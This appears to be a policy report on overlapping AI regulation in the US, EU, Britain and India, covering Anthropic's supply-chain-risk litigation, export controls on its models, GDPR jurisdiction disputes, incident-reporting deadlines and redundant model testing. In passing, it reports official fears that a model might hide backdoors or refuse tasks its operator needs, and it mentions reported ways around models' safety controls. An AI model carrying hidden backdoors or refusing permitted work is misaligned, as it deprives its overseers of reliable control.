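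Civilian departments also changed direction. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on March 2 that his department was ending all use of Anthropic's products. On April 17, he and the White House chief of staff met Amodei to discuss how the government might use Mythos. Around the same time, news outlets reported that the White House budget office was preparing rules to let agencies use the model.

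A department can reasonably refuse to depend on a supplier in battle and still use its software to look for holes in its own networks. A refusal by the model could get people killed in combat but would only waste time in a search for flaws. But the department's written objections went beyond reliability. In a four-page memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael described Claude as a "black box" controlled by a hostile party that could hide biases or backdoors in it. An agency that believed this would be unwise to let the company's newest model examine its systems. Yet on March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract to say that they were "very close".

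The NSA may not have broken any rule, because Hegseth had allowed six months for the transition and a court had suspended part of the designation by April. Anthropic did not face contradictory orders, since it could sell to the NSA while losing the rest of the department's business. Contractors had a harder problem because they had to guess whether they would lose military work by using Claude. Anthropic gave the court evidence that the blacklisting would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and the government did not rebut it.

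Under the voluntary testing framework of August, Anthropic was among the companies expected to submit unreleased models to a review in which the NSA, which is part of the department, has a key role. The department would therefore get early access to Anthropic's most sensitive products while telling judges that it could not trust the company.

### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in separate courts. A district court in California heard the case on a provision Congress passed in 2010. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains. Anthropic filed both cases on March 9.

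| Date in 2026 | Court | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | California | Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked Hegseth's directive and the designation under the 2010 law |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | Judges refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, but sped up the case |
| August 27 | California | Lin ruled for Anthropic on most claims and granted a permanent injunction |
| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | Judges upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one |
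| October 13 | D.C. Circuit | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The 2010 law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people cannot inspect. Anthropic also could not see, alter or shut down a model once the department was running it. The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin also found that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

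The D.C. Circuit's majority read the 2018 law more broadly. It held that a company can "manipulate" a system without hostile purpose, so the department needed to consider only what Anthropic might do, not its motives. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from doing work the department considered necessary (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had aimed the law at deception and that it did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

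Henderson's objection matters for other suppliers too, because software licences often limit what a buyer may do. On the majority's reading, a supplier that openly enforces a limit the department dislikes could count as a security risk. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, makes this its main criticism. The majority would answer that a general cannot rely on a tool that may refuse a task, whatever the supplier's reasons. That is a good argument for buying a different tool, but a weaker one for applying a label that Congress created with saboteurs in mind.

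The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. Lin did not require the department to buy Claude, and the D.C. Circuit did not revive the boycott or Trump's order to the other agencies. The department may therefore exclude Claude from its own work, while its contractors remain free to use Claude for other customers. This could change, because the request for a rehearing was still pending on November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it, because the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

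The department, meanwhile, was slow to carry out its decision. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described the last stage of the plan. According to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), the BBC reported on October 5 that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. The department had planned to finish by the end of August, but Claude was built into too many systems, including Maven, which sorts and analyses intelligence. It is unclear whether the NSA also stopped using Mythos.

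### Eighteen days of export controls

Executive Order 14409 created a voluntary route for testing models. Ten days later, on June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it would need a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use two models it had just released, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not reliably separate American users from foreign ones, so it switched both models off for everybody, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

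The letter was probably an "is-informed" letter, in which Commerce privately tells a company that a particular export needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* traces this power to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and to controls on exports that might help somebody develop weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has used the power fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to named buyers in China, but had never before used it to shut out all foreigners. The government published neither the letter nor its reasons. Anthropic said that officials were worried about reported ways around the models' safety controls, and argued that the weaknesses were minor and common to other companies' models.

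A normal application for an export licence goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments for review. In July, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that an is-informed letter does not need those departments' formal approval and that there had been no interagency review (S&P Global, 2026). He said Commerce had acted on its own evaluation of the risks, and named CAISI as the office that makes such evaluations.

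Skipping the review harmed users inside and outside government. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). The NSA belongs to one of the departments that would normally have reviewed the licence, so even a short consultation might have revealed the problem. A week before the letter, Trump had also signed the memorandum telling defence and intelligence agencies to give their staff the most advanced models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration among security companies at a time when Anthropic had been planning to let more businesses use the technology. One purpose of the June 2 order was to give defenders a head start.

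Reviews take time, and a dangerous model spreads quickly. If officials believed that foreign attackers could use Mythos 5 that weekend, Commerce was right not to wait weeks for three departments to comment. But that urgency justifies only a quick letter followed by a prompt review, with Commerce giving its reasons to the public or at least to the other departments. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected that this block did not follow a transparent process based on technical facts.

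The letter did not create contradictory demands, because it was the only text that bound Anthropic. The June 2 order was voluntary, and the memorandum was addressed to agencies. Commerce also did not break the order's rule against licensing, which applies only to the testing framework and does not affect the older export powers. Companies could still reasonably have been confused. They had read in an official document that the government would not require permission for new models, and ten days later one of them needed a licence.

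Kessler cleared up part of the confusion at the hearing when he was asked whether the government could make the next company come forward. He said companies now knew that Commerce had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the order. The route was still officially voluntary, but a developer that ignored it had reason to expect a letter. Members of both parties were uneasy. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained about making policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether scrutinizing the bureau's policies was more important than funding its enforcement.

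Commerce eased the controls in late June by letting approved "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 while Fable 5 stayed restricted, according to GovConWire. It lifted the controls on June 30 after further testing, though in July S&P Global described the outcome as a partial reversal.

The government informally held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that summer, while OpenAI gave the model a two-week limited rollout. Within a few weeks, one leading developer had faced a legal ban and another an informal delay, under rules that neither the public nor other developers could read. This treatment was inconsistent and left the next company poorly prepared, but OpenAI could comply with everything the government asked of it.

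The June controls might have put American and EU demands in real contradiction if they had lasted five weeks longer, but no such case has arisen. Since August 2 the EU AI Office has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model on the European market. Its staff are foreign nationals under American law, so a developer without a licence from Commerce would have had to refuse the Office or violate the controls. Leaving the European market would not have fully avoided the conflict, because the Office could still ask about a model that Europeans had already used.

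### Hamburg, Dublin and Meta's training data

In the dispute over Meta's plan to train AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts, the agencies were applying the same law, the GDPR. Meta announced the plan in the spring of 2024, and the campaign group noyb filed complaints in eleven countries. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead regulator, persuaded Meta to pause in June 2024.

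The legal question was whether Meta could rely on its "legitimate interests" or had to ask each user for consent. A company relying on legitimate interests must have a lawful aim, need the data to achieve it, avoid overriding the rights of the people concerned, and let them object. The last two conditions are hard to judge when a company trains a model on posts, because a post may mention people who have no account, and removing a person's data from a trained model is difficult.

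The Irish authority asked the European Data Protection Board for a common position. In December 2024 the Board answered that legitimate interests could be a lawful basis for developing AI models, depending on the facts of each case. This settled the principle, but regulators could still disagree about how it applied to Meta.

Meta said in April 2025 that it would start training on May 27. On May 21 the Irish authority described the improvements Meta had made, including clearer notices, an easier objection form and measures to remove identifying details. The authority did not stop the training, but required Meta to report in October on how well the safeguards worked. Hamburg's data protection commissioner, whose city hosts Meta's German office, was not satisfied. He had already begun an urgent procedure, an exception in the GDPR that lets an authority protect its own residents for up to three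 months without waiting for the lead authority.

On May 23, in a separate case, a court in Cologne refused a consumer organisation's request to stop the training and noted that its view matched the Irish authority's. On May 27, the day Meta planned to begin, Hamburg dropped its procedure. Its commissioner said that acting for Germany alone was the wrong way to settle a disagreement across Europe, and that the authorities would evaluate Meta's training together.

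Meta never faced contradictory demands, and would not have even if the Hamburg authority had gone ahead. The Dublin authority had allowed the training but not ordered it, so Meta could have satisfied both by leaving out posts from people in Germany. The larger risk was that Meta would have had to use a different training set for each country, which is expensive and might in practice have decided the matter for the whole EU.

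The lead agency held the common position together, but the outcome doesn't show whether that position was right. Hamburg gave way on procedure without conceding that the training was lawful, and the Cologne court ruled only on an urgent application. People who objected to the training could also complain that the dispute ended on the day the training began. Britain, which is outside the EU system and has a single data protection authority, the ICO, moved faster. The ICO also obtained a pause in June 2024, and Meta announced that September that it would resume. The ICO stressed that it had not approved the plan and would monitor it.

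### One leak and its deadlines

Demands accumulate most plainly in reporting rules. Suppose a bank's AI assistant begins showing customers other people's account details. Staff notice at 9:00 on a Monday. By the afternoon they know the leak affects 40,000 of the 300,000 customers who use the assistant, or about 13 percent. EU rules treat more than 10 percent as one sign of a "major" incident, and at 15:00 the bank classifies the leak as major.

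The table gives the bank's own deadlines, first in the EU and then in India. The EU's financial rules come from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA).

| Where | Who must hear | Rule | Deadline in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Financial supervisor, first notice (DORA) | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after noticing it | Monday 19:00 |
| EU | Financial supervisor, intermediate report (DORA) | 72 hours after the first notice | Thursday 19:00 |
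| EU | Financial supervisor, final report (DORA) | One month after the intermediate report | A month after Thursday |
| EU | Data protection authority (GDPR) | 72 hours after becoming aware | Thursday 9:00 |
| EU | Affected customers (GDPR) | Without undue delay if the risk to them is high | No fixed hour |
| EU | Investors, if the bank is listed and the leak could move its share price | As soon as possible | No fixed hour |
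| EU | Market surveillance authority (AI Act) | 15 days for most serious incidents, if the system is high-risk | Probably none |
| India | Reserve Bank of India | 2 to 6 hours | Monday 11:00 to 15:00 |
| India | CERT-In | 6 hours after noticing | Monday 15:00 |
| India | Data Protection Board, once the duty applies | At once, with details within 72 hours | Thursday 9:00 |
| India | Affected customers, once the duty applies | Without delay | No fixed hour |
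| India | Stock exchanges, if the bank is listed and the leak is material | 12 hours if the cause is internal, 24 if external | Monday 21:00 or Tuesday 9:00 |

The AI Act probably adds nothing here because an assistant that answers questions about accounts is not normally a high-risk system. A system that decided who could borrow would be high-risk, but its provider, which may not be the bank, would have to make the report. The high-risk duties also do not apply until December 2027.

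The bank's suppliers may have deadlines too. Banks report under DORA, but a cloud company reports under the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, which gives it 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice and a month for a final report. Since September 2026 the Cyber Resilience Act has also set 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines for makers of software products when attackers exploit a flaw in their product or a severe incident affects its security. If the fault lay in a frontier model that poses systemic risk, its developer would have to report a serious incident to the EU AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code gives these developers between two and fifteen days, depending on the harm.

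A bank can obey all of these rules. None of them forbids an early report, so a bank that meets the shortest deadline can meet the others. The Indian bank must have told two authorities by 15:00, when the European bank has only just decided how serious the leak is. The extra work falls on the people trying to stop the leak, who must describe it several times while they are still finding out what happened. Their first estimate will often be wrong, and a bank that reports 5,000 affected customers to one authority and 40,000 to another may have to explain the difference to both.

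In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single portal, run by the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, for reporting incidents under the GDPR, DORA, NIS2 and some other laws. The proposal would also extend the GDPR deadline from 72 to 96 hours and apply it only to breaches that put people at high risk. The European bank in the example now files four reports with two authorities. Under the proposal, its deadline for reporting to the data protection authority would move to Friday morning, so its Thursday evening report could serve that authority too. The bank would then file three reports in one place.

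The shared portal would not change Monday's 19:00 deadline, which causes the most pressure, and each authority could still open its own investigation. The portal would also hold early descriptions of security failures across Europe, which would make it an attractive target for attackers.

India could gain more from a single form, because the Reserve Bank and CERT-In both already require reports within six hours at most. But either the Reserve Bank would have to accept reports through a MeitY body, or that body would have to accept them through the Reserve Bank, and only the government or Parliament could settle that. The confidential database of AI incidents that MeitY's committee proposed in 2025 would add another place to report unless it used the reports companies already make.

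### Britain and India

There seems to be no public case of two British regulators, or two Indian ones, giving a company contradictory orders about AI.

Britain's nearest example concerns testing whether AI models will produce child abuse images. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess the risk that people will use their services to make or share such images, but making one is a crime even for a developer that only wants to check whether its model would refuse. A careful company could therefore have been under pressure to examine a risk that the criminal law stopped it from examining directly. The conflict was not complete, because Ofcom never ordered anyone to generate the images and a company could assess the risk in other ways. But it was serious enough for the government to announce in November 2025 that it would change the law to let authorised organisations carry out the tests.

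Age checks cause a milder tension. Ofcom expects sites with pornography to make sure users are adults, while data protection law requires them to collect no more personal data than they need. A site can do both by using a service that confirms a user's age without passing on their identity.

India's data protection act requires companies to erase personal data they no longer need, but it exempts data that another law requires them to keep, so it does not conflict with CERT-In's rule that companies keep system logs for 180 days. Two government committees disagreed about copyright in 2025, but they were only giving advice. MeitY alone issued the advisory on untested models that it withdrew in 2024.

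The lack of contradictions is only weak evidence of good coordination. Most of what Indian and British agencies have issued specifically on AI is guidance, which a company can ignore if it conflicts with an order. If India passes the law its IT minister now wants, binding AI rules will for the first time apply alongside the central bank's and the securities regulator's own rules, and the drafters will have to decide which prevail.

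## Did AI companies shop for the friendliest agency?

A company that dislikes one agency's demands may try to deal with another. AI companies have influenced who oversees them by choosing which country to be based in, by lobbying over which agency should get a new job, and by bypassing one official to appeal to another. Any of these counts as forum shopping only if the company chose the agency because it expected better treatment there. Dated documents record a company's choice of base, while informal appeals are known almost entirely from anonymous sources.

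### OpenAI's move to Ireland

The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, applies in thirty countries, including three outside the EU. If a company has no establishment in any of them, each national authority can act on behalf of its own residents. Once the company has a main establishment in one of them, that country's authority becomes the lead agency for the company's cross-border use of data, under a rule called the "one-stop shop". The other authorities can object to its draft decisions but normally cannot issue their own. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board decides.

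OpenAI had no European establishment when it launched ChatGPT. The dates below come from a Rome civil court's judgment (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) and PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine* (2026).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 30, 2022 | OpenAI launched ChatGPT |
| March 20, 2023 | A fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations |
| March 24, 2023 | OpenAI founded an Irish subsidiary |
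| March 30, 2023 | Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned ChatGPT from using Italians' data, and OpenAI suspended the service there |
| April 11, 2023 | The Garante suspended the ban and set conditions |
| January 26, 2024 | The Garante opened formal proceedings that could lead to a fine |
| February 15, 2024 | Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's European establishment and became its lead authority |
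| November 2, 2024 | The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month publicity campaign |
| March 18, 2026 | The Rome court annulled the Garante's decision |

OpenAI founded the Irish company six days before the Italian ban, so the ban did not prompt it. OpenAI had probably begun preparing before the fault too. The ban may still have affected its later moves. OpenAI opened a Dublin office in September 2023 and later emailed European users that the Irish company would take responsibility for their data on February 15, according to ITPro's *OpenAI’s Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny*.

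Founding a subsidiary is also not enough to change regulators. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* explains that a subsidiary counts as an establishment only if it carries on real activity through stable arrangements. Almost eleven months passed before the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's. Lukasz Olejnik, a privacy researcher whose complaint had started a Polish investigation of OpenAI, told ITPro that the American headquarters still made the substantial decisions about the product's design.

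The Garante had found that OpenAI trained its models without identifying a legal basis, did not report the March fault, told users too little about their data and had no system for checking users' ages. OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds, but the court considered only the first, that Italy no longer had the power to decide. The court relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority if the company acquires a main establishment before a final decision.

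The Garante had anticipated this argument. It had sent Ireland the part of the case about continuing breaches and kept the breaches it considered finished before February 2024. The court rejected this distinction because it would make an authority's power depend on how long each breach had lasted, and a judge would have to examine the merits of the case just to find out which authority could hear it. The court also noted that other authorities had given their OpenAI files to Ireland. For example, a complaint made to the Dutch authority in October 2023 went to Dublin the following April, and the Irish authority dealt with it as an amicable settlement in May 2025 (Data Protection Commission (2025)).

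The court's rule is clear and makes it unlikely that two authorities will punish the same conduct. But it lets a company under investigation change who decides its case at any time before the decision, and it may leave no authority able to decide it. Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, point out that the court never explained how the Irish authority could acquire power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an establishment in Ireland. OpenAI's 72-hour deadline for reporting the March fault, for example, passed before its Irish subsidiary existed. The law firm ADVANT Nctm takes the opposite view in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), arguing that the allegations remain intact and Ireland will presumably deal with them.

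A single judge made this ruling, and the Garante could still appeal to Italy's supreme court when the reasons came out in May. The case matters beyond Italy because no other European authority had issued a final decision on the launch of ChatGPT, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The ban had more lasting effects than the fine. Within weeks of the ban, OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let people keep their data out of training and added an age check.

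OpenAI benefited from its move to Ireland, but no public evidence shows that it chose Ireland in the hope of lenient treatment, and the court made no finding on its intentions. Avoiding simultaneous investigations by up to thirty countries is enough to explain why it wanted a single regulator. But it could also have had a single regulator by basing itself in Italy or Germany, so this doesn't explain why it chose Ireland.

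### DeepSeek without a European base

A company with no European base can be investigated by many countries' authorities, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek was. In January 2025 the Garante asked DeepSeek how it used Italians' data. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and the GDPR did not apply to it, according to Chambers' *Information Technology 2026* (2026). The Garante replied that the company plainly offered its chatbot to Italians, and on January 30 it banned DeepSeek from using their data. Authorities in twelve other countries, from Ireland to Croatia, began their own investigations, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026). Their representatives discussed the company at a meeting in February, and a spokesperson for the Board said afterward that more actions might follow (Reuters' *DeepSeek may face further regulatory actions, EU privacy watchdog says* (2025)).

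The authorities had plenty of legal power but little influence over the company. In June the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025), who considered DeepSeek's transfers of users' data to China unlawful, reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. The Digital Services Act requires app stores to consider such reports but not to agree with them. By August Google had declined to remove the app and Apple had not responded, according to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*. Italy's ban was still in force in March 2026. South Korea's single authority negotiated changes with DeepSeek, and the service resumed there within ten weeks.

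A base in Europe brings a company one regulator instead of many, but it also gives that regulator an office to inspect and a local company to fine. A developer with few European customers might reasonably choose not to open one. Christakis and Monga worry about a developer that stays out at first and opens a base later. If DeepSeek had opened a genuine European establishment a month before one of the authorities fined it, the Rome court's reasoning would have ended every pending national case, and the new lead authority might not have had power over what had already happened.

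The choice of base also matters only under some laws. The European Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act because it has 159 million users a month, according to *Brussels places ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act* (Kitson, 2026). The Commission therefore supervises ChatGPT, and the EU AI Office supervises OpenAI's models. OpenAI would have the same two supervisors if it had settled in Rome.

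### Is the Irish authority lenient?

Critics have long called the Irish authority slow and too lenient with the technology companies that have their European headquarters in Dublin. In 2021 other national authorities objected to its draft decision on WhatsApp's privacy notices, and the Board made it raise the fine considerably, to €225 million. In January 2025 the EU's General Court ruled that the Irish authority had been wrong to refuse to investigate a complaint about Meta from May 2018, PPC Land reports. The campaign group noyb has calculated that the authority collected only 0.6% of the fines it announced against large companies. In 2025 noyb also objected when Ireland appointed a commissioner who had worked for Meta for nearly eight years.

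The figure for collected fines is weaker evidence of leniency than it looks, because companies can delay payment by appealing and the authority does not control how long the courts take. The authority had imposed €4.04 billion in fines by the end of 2025, including €530 million against TikTok that year, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026). Across Europe, only 1.3% of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. Portugal's authority opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and issued two fines totalling €47,000, so a company looking only for a regulator that rarely issued fines had other options.

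The Irish authority has also acted on AI without fining anyone. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' posts, and X agreed to stop permanently. No lead authority had used such powers over AI before. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), published on December 4, announced that several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents could read, but had now promised not to. The authority did not name the companies, so outsiders cannot check whether they keep their promises.

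This way of working gives developers a legitimate reason to prefer Dublin. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) describes its supervision of AI products as a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, in which it tries to influence a product's design before launch. Before ChatGPT Agent, a tool that carries out tasks for users, went on sale in the EU in July 2025, the commission reviewed OpenAI's own assessment of the privacy risks, asked for a demonstration and obtained clearer information for users. Developers are likely to value early advice from officials who have seen competitors' products. At the conference Linkomies reported in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*, a deputy commissioner said AI took up a quarter of the authority's engagement with companies.

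The Irish authority's expertise is hard to separate from any leniency, because it knows so much about large AI developers partly through being responsible for so many of them. OpenAI could also have chosen Dublin for its taxes, its use of English or the other American companies there, without considering data protection. The best evidence would be a comparison of how two authorities treated the same conduct, which Ireland could still provide by examining the breaches for which Italy fined OpenAI. The dispute over Meta's training data nearly provided such a comparison, because Hamburg's regulator was less satisfied than Dublin's with the same safeguards, but Hamburg withdrew before deciding anything.

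### Banks with two examiners

Economists have measured the difference between regulators in American banking. A state-chartered bank has both a state supervisor and a federal one. In many cases the two take turns examining it on a fixed schedule. After each visit, the examiner rates the bank from 1 (best) to 5 on matters such as its capital, loan quality and management.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and colleagues, 2014) used the rotation of federal and state bank examiners as a natural experiment. Banks have no say in which examiners come next, so weak banks cannot seek out lenient ones, and the effect of the examiner can be separated from the condition of the bank. If a bank's rating regularly worsens when federal examiners arrive and recovers when state examiners return, the examiners must account for at least part of the change.

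Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners partly undid this by upgrading banks more often. After federal examinations, banks reported worse loans, held more capital and earned less on their assets. Where state supervisors were more lenient than federal ones, more banks failed and fewer repaid the government's financial-crisis aid.

The study found no evidence that state examiners were lenient toward future employers. They seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and differences in staff and money explained some of the remaining gap. This matters for judging Ireland, because a regulator can be lenient without any improper motive if the companies it supervises are important to the local economy.

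Because the rotation removes the bank's choice, the study measures how differently two regulators treat the same bank, not how often banks take advantage of the difference. Countrywide, then the largest mortgage lender in the United States, could choose its regulator. In March 2007 it exchanged its national bank charter for a savings charter, moving from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Reserve to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which regulated savings institutions and was funded by their fees. In the Washington Post article *Banking Regulator Played Advocate Over Enforcement*, Appelbaum and Nakashima (2008) reported that executives at the negotiations remembered the agency presenting itself as less antagonistic than Countrywide's existing regulator.

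The OpenAI case lacks this kind of testimony about motive. Even so, the change of regulator can't explain most of Countrywide's losses, because the company had made many of its riskiest loans before it switched in March 2007. Bank of America agreed to buy Countrywide in January 2008. In 2010 Congress passed a law that abolished the savings regulator and restricted charter changes by banks under enforcement orders. The GDPR, as the Rome court interpreted it, has no similar restriction on companies that move while a case is pending.

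### Lobbying over who tests models

In Washington, developers could not change which agency tested their models by moving, so they argued about whether CAISI or the intelligence agencies should do it. OpenAI publicly called for strengthening CAISI the same week Trump signed the June order, according to Gizmodo. Horizon reports that others in the industry also wanted CAISI to keep evaluating models and to have a more central role.

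The companies may have preferred CAISI to the NSA out of self-interest. CAISI had no power over them and its staff already knew them, whereas the NSA belongs to a department that was then in court against Anthropic. A careful developer could also have preferred CAISI for its work on biological risks, or because published findings might reassure customers. Foreign buyers might distrust a model that an American spy agency had examined before they could use it.

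OpenAI does not seem to have been seeking the weakest possible oversight when it supported CAISI. A company that wanted no oversight could have backed the White House aides who opposed any testing regime, and a stronger CAISI would have been a more demanding tester. The agencies may also not have been true alternatives, since Horizon cites reports that the NSA's AI Security Center was already working with CAISI on evaluations.

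The Next Web, citing unnamed officials, reported Commerce's warning that companies would not cooperate with intelligence agencies. The department was defending its own territory, but the warning also shows how a voluntary system can encourage agencies to compete for companies, as the savings regulator did for Countrywide. If companies are free to leave, an agency that wants the job has a reason to please them, and an official who proposes tougher tests can expect colleagues to warn that no companies will take part.

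In this case the companies' preference did not prevail, since the leading role went to the NSA, and they have kept cooperating anyway.

### Past one official to another

Companies can lobby publicly over an agency's role, but they usually appeal to sympathetic officials in private. The clearest American example is the collapse of the order that Trump was due to sign on May 21. Frazier (2026), in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, relying largely on Politico's reporting, writes that Trump reportedly withdrew it at the request of David Sacks, his former AI adviser, who claimed to speak for people in the industry. Sacks reportedly argued that developers were already cooperating with the government before releasing models, and that the order might slow American companies while their lead over China was narrow.

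The public record confirms only part of this. The reason Trump gave for cancelling the signing matches the second argument attributed to Sacks. Accounts of Sacks's role and of what he told the president come from unnamed sources, as does the report that neither Cairncross nor Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent knew in advance. No named company has said it asked Sacks to intervene. One unnamed industry representative called the whole process "a mess", which doesn't suggest that the industry controlled it.

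The outcome was also odd for companies looking for a friendly tester. The draft that Trump dropped would have strengthened CAISI, which OpenAI was asking for two weeks later, but the order that replaced it favoured the NSA. Whatever Sacks told the president, AI companies did not all want the same thing, and the intervention helped those that wanted less regulation but hurt those that wanted a civilian tester.

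Amazon's approach to Bessent is harder to judge. Axios reported in June that Amazon had raised concerns about safety issues at Anthropic with the Treasury secretary, although he did not directly oversee AI testing. Axios gave this one sentence, without naming a source or describing the concerns. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models, so it had inside knowledge and a commercial interest. Axios did not report whether Amazon also went to CAISI, or whether the conversation influenced the export controls that Commerce imposed on Anthropic that month.

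If Amazon bypassed the official testers because it expected the Treasury to be more receptive, that fits the pattern of forum shopping, though Amazon was not the company in trouble. A simpler explanation is that Bessent was the cabinet member most visibly worried about Anthropic's models, and a source told Axios that the private sector trusted him as a "sober actor". With nobody in government clearly responsible for AI safety, it would make sense for a company to take a warning to someone likely to act on it.

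Anthropic had its own reason to value Bessent because it was at odds with the Department of War. Axios reported that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, responded to his concerns about Mythos by helping to reopen contact with the company. Nobody outside the meetings knows what Anthropic, Amazon or Sacks asked for, although Anthropic's lawsuits against the department are on the public record.

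### Britain and India

There seems to be no documented case of an AI company in Britain or India steering its case from one agency to another. Both countries assign most responsibilities by type of business or harm, which leaves companies less room to choose. A bank in India remains under the Reserve Bank of India if it moves its office to another city, and an app that handles Britons' personal data comes under the ICO wherever its makers are based.

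A company in Britain can avoid the medicines regulator by not presenting its chatbot as a medical device, but that decision usually reflects what the company wants to sell, and it doesn't put the company under a friendlier agency. A developer that declines to show a model to the UK AI Security Institute is refusing oversight, which matters more than preferring one overseer to another.

In India, start-ups and investors who objected to MeitY's 2024 advisory on untested models complained to MeitY rather than to another agency. India's disputes about AI have mostly been about whether any agency should have a particular power, and companies have had few chances to choose between two agencies that already had it. That could change if the law the IT minister now wants creates an AI regulator alongside the central bank and the securities regulator and lets firms decide which to approach first.

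## Did a second agency catch what the first missed?

Overlap can also help, and two cases already described come close to useful redundancy. Italy's data protection authority acted on ChatGPT before any other in Europe, and the ICO could investigate xAI over Grok when Ofcom could not. But in neither case did one agency find a flaw that another had missed when examining the same thing. The best place to look for that is the testing of frontier models, because several bodies examine the same model for the same dangers.

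### Landau's airliner

Martin Landau, an American political scientist, made the classic argument for duplication in government in a 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. It opens with a flight on which the rudder malfunctioned. The pilot explained afterwards that the danger had been smaller than it seemed, because he could compensate with other features of the aircraft. Landau argued that an airliner is reliable because it is very redundant, and that the same could be true of government.

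Landau also argued that officials seldom know in advance which plan will work, so every plan is an experiment that needs something to compare it with. He therefore wanted agencies to follow several strategies separately and at the same time. In an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts", he wrote, nobody could detect an error. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) applies this to the F-35 fighter, which has no rival programme to measure it against. If only one agency tests an AI model and finds it safe, outsiders can't tell whether the model is safe or the test was poor. If a second agency disagrees, at least one of them has made a mistake, and somebody can look for it.

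### How much does a second tester add?

Suppose, as an invented example, that a tester misses a dangerous flaw 30% of the time. If a second tester is equally good and its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, both miss the flaw 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3).

Suppose that half of each tester's misses come from a shared blind spot, such as a kind of attack that neither has thought of. Both always miss those flaws, which are 15% of the total. Each also misses another 15% through its own mistakes, and about 2.6% of all flaws are missed by both testers this way. In total, both testers miss about 17.6% of flaws, almost twice as many as two independent testers would.

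A tester who knows that somebody else will check may also work less hard. If one careful tester misses 30% of flaws, two less careful testers with independent mistakes do worse together once each misses more than about 55%, because 0.55 × 0.55 is about 0.3. If both also share the blind spot that hides 15% of flaws, they do worse once each misses more than about 51% in total.

| Testers | Each misses | All miss |
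|---|---|---|
| One careful tester | 30% | 30% |
| Two, with independent mistakes | 30% | 9% |
| Two, with half of their misses in common | 30% | 17.6% |
| Two relaxed testers, with independent mistakes | 55% | 30% |
| Two relaxed testers, with a 15% shared blind spot | 51% | 30% |

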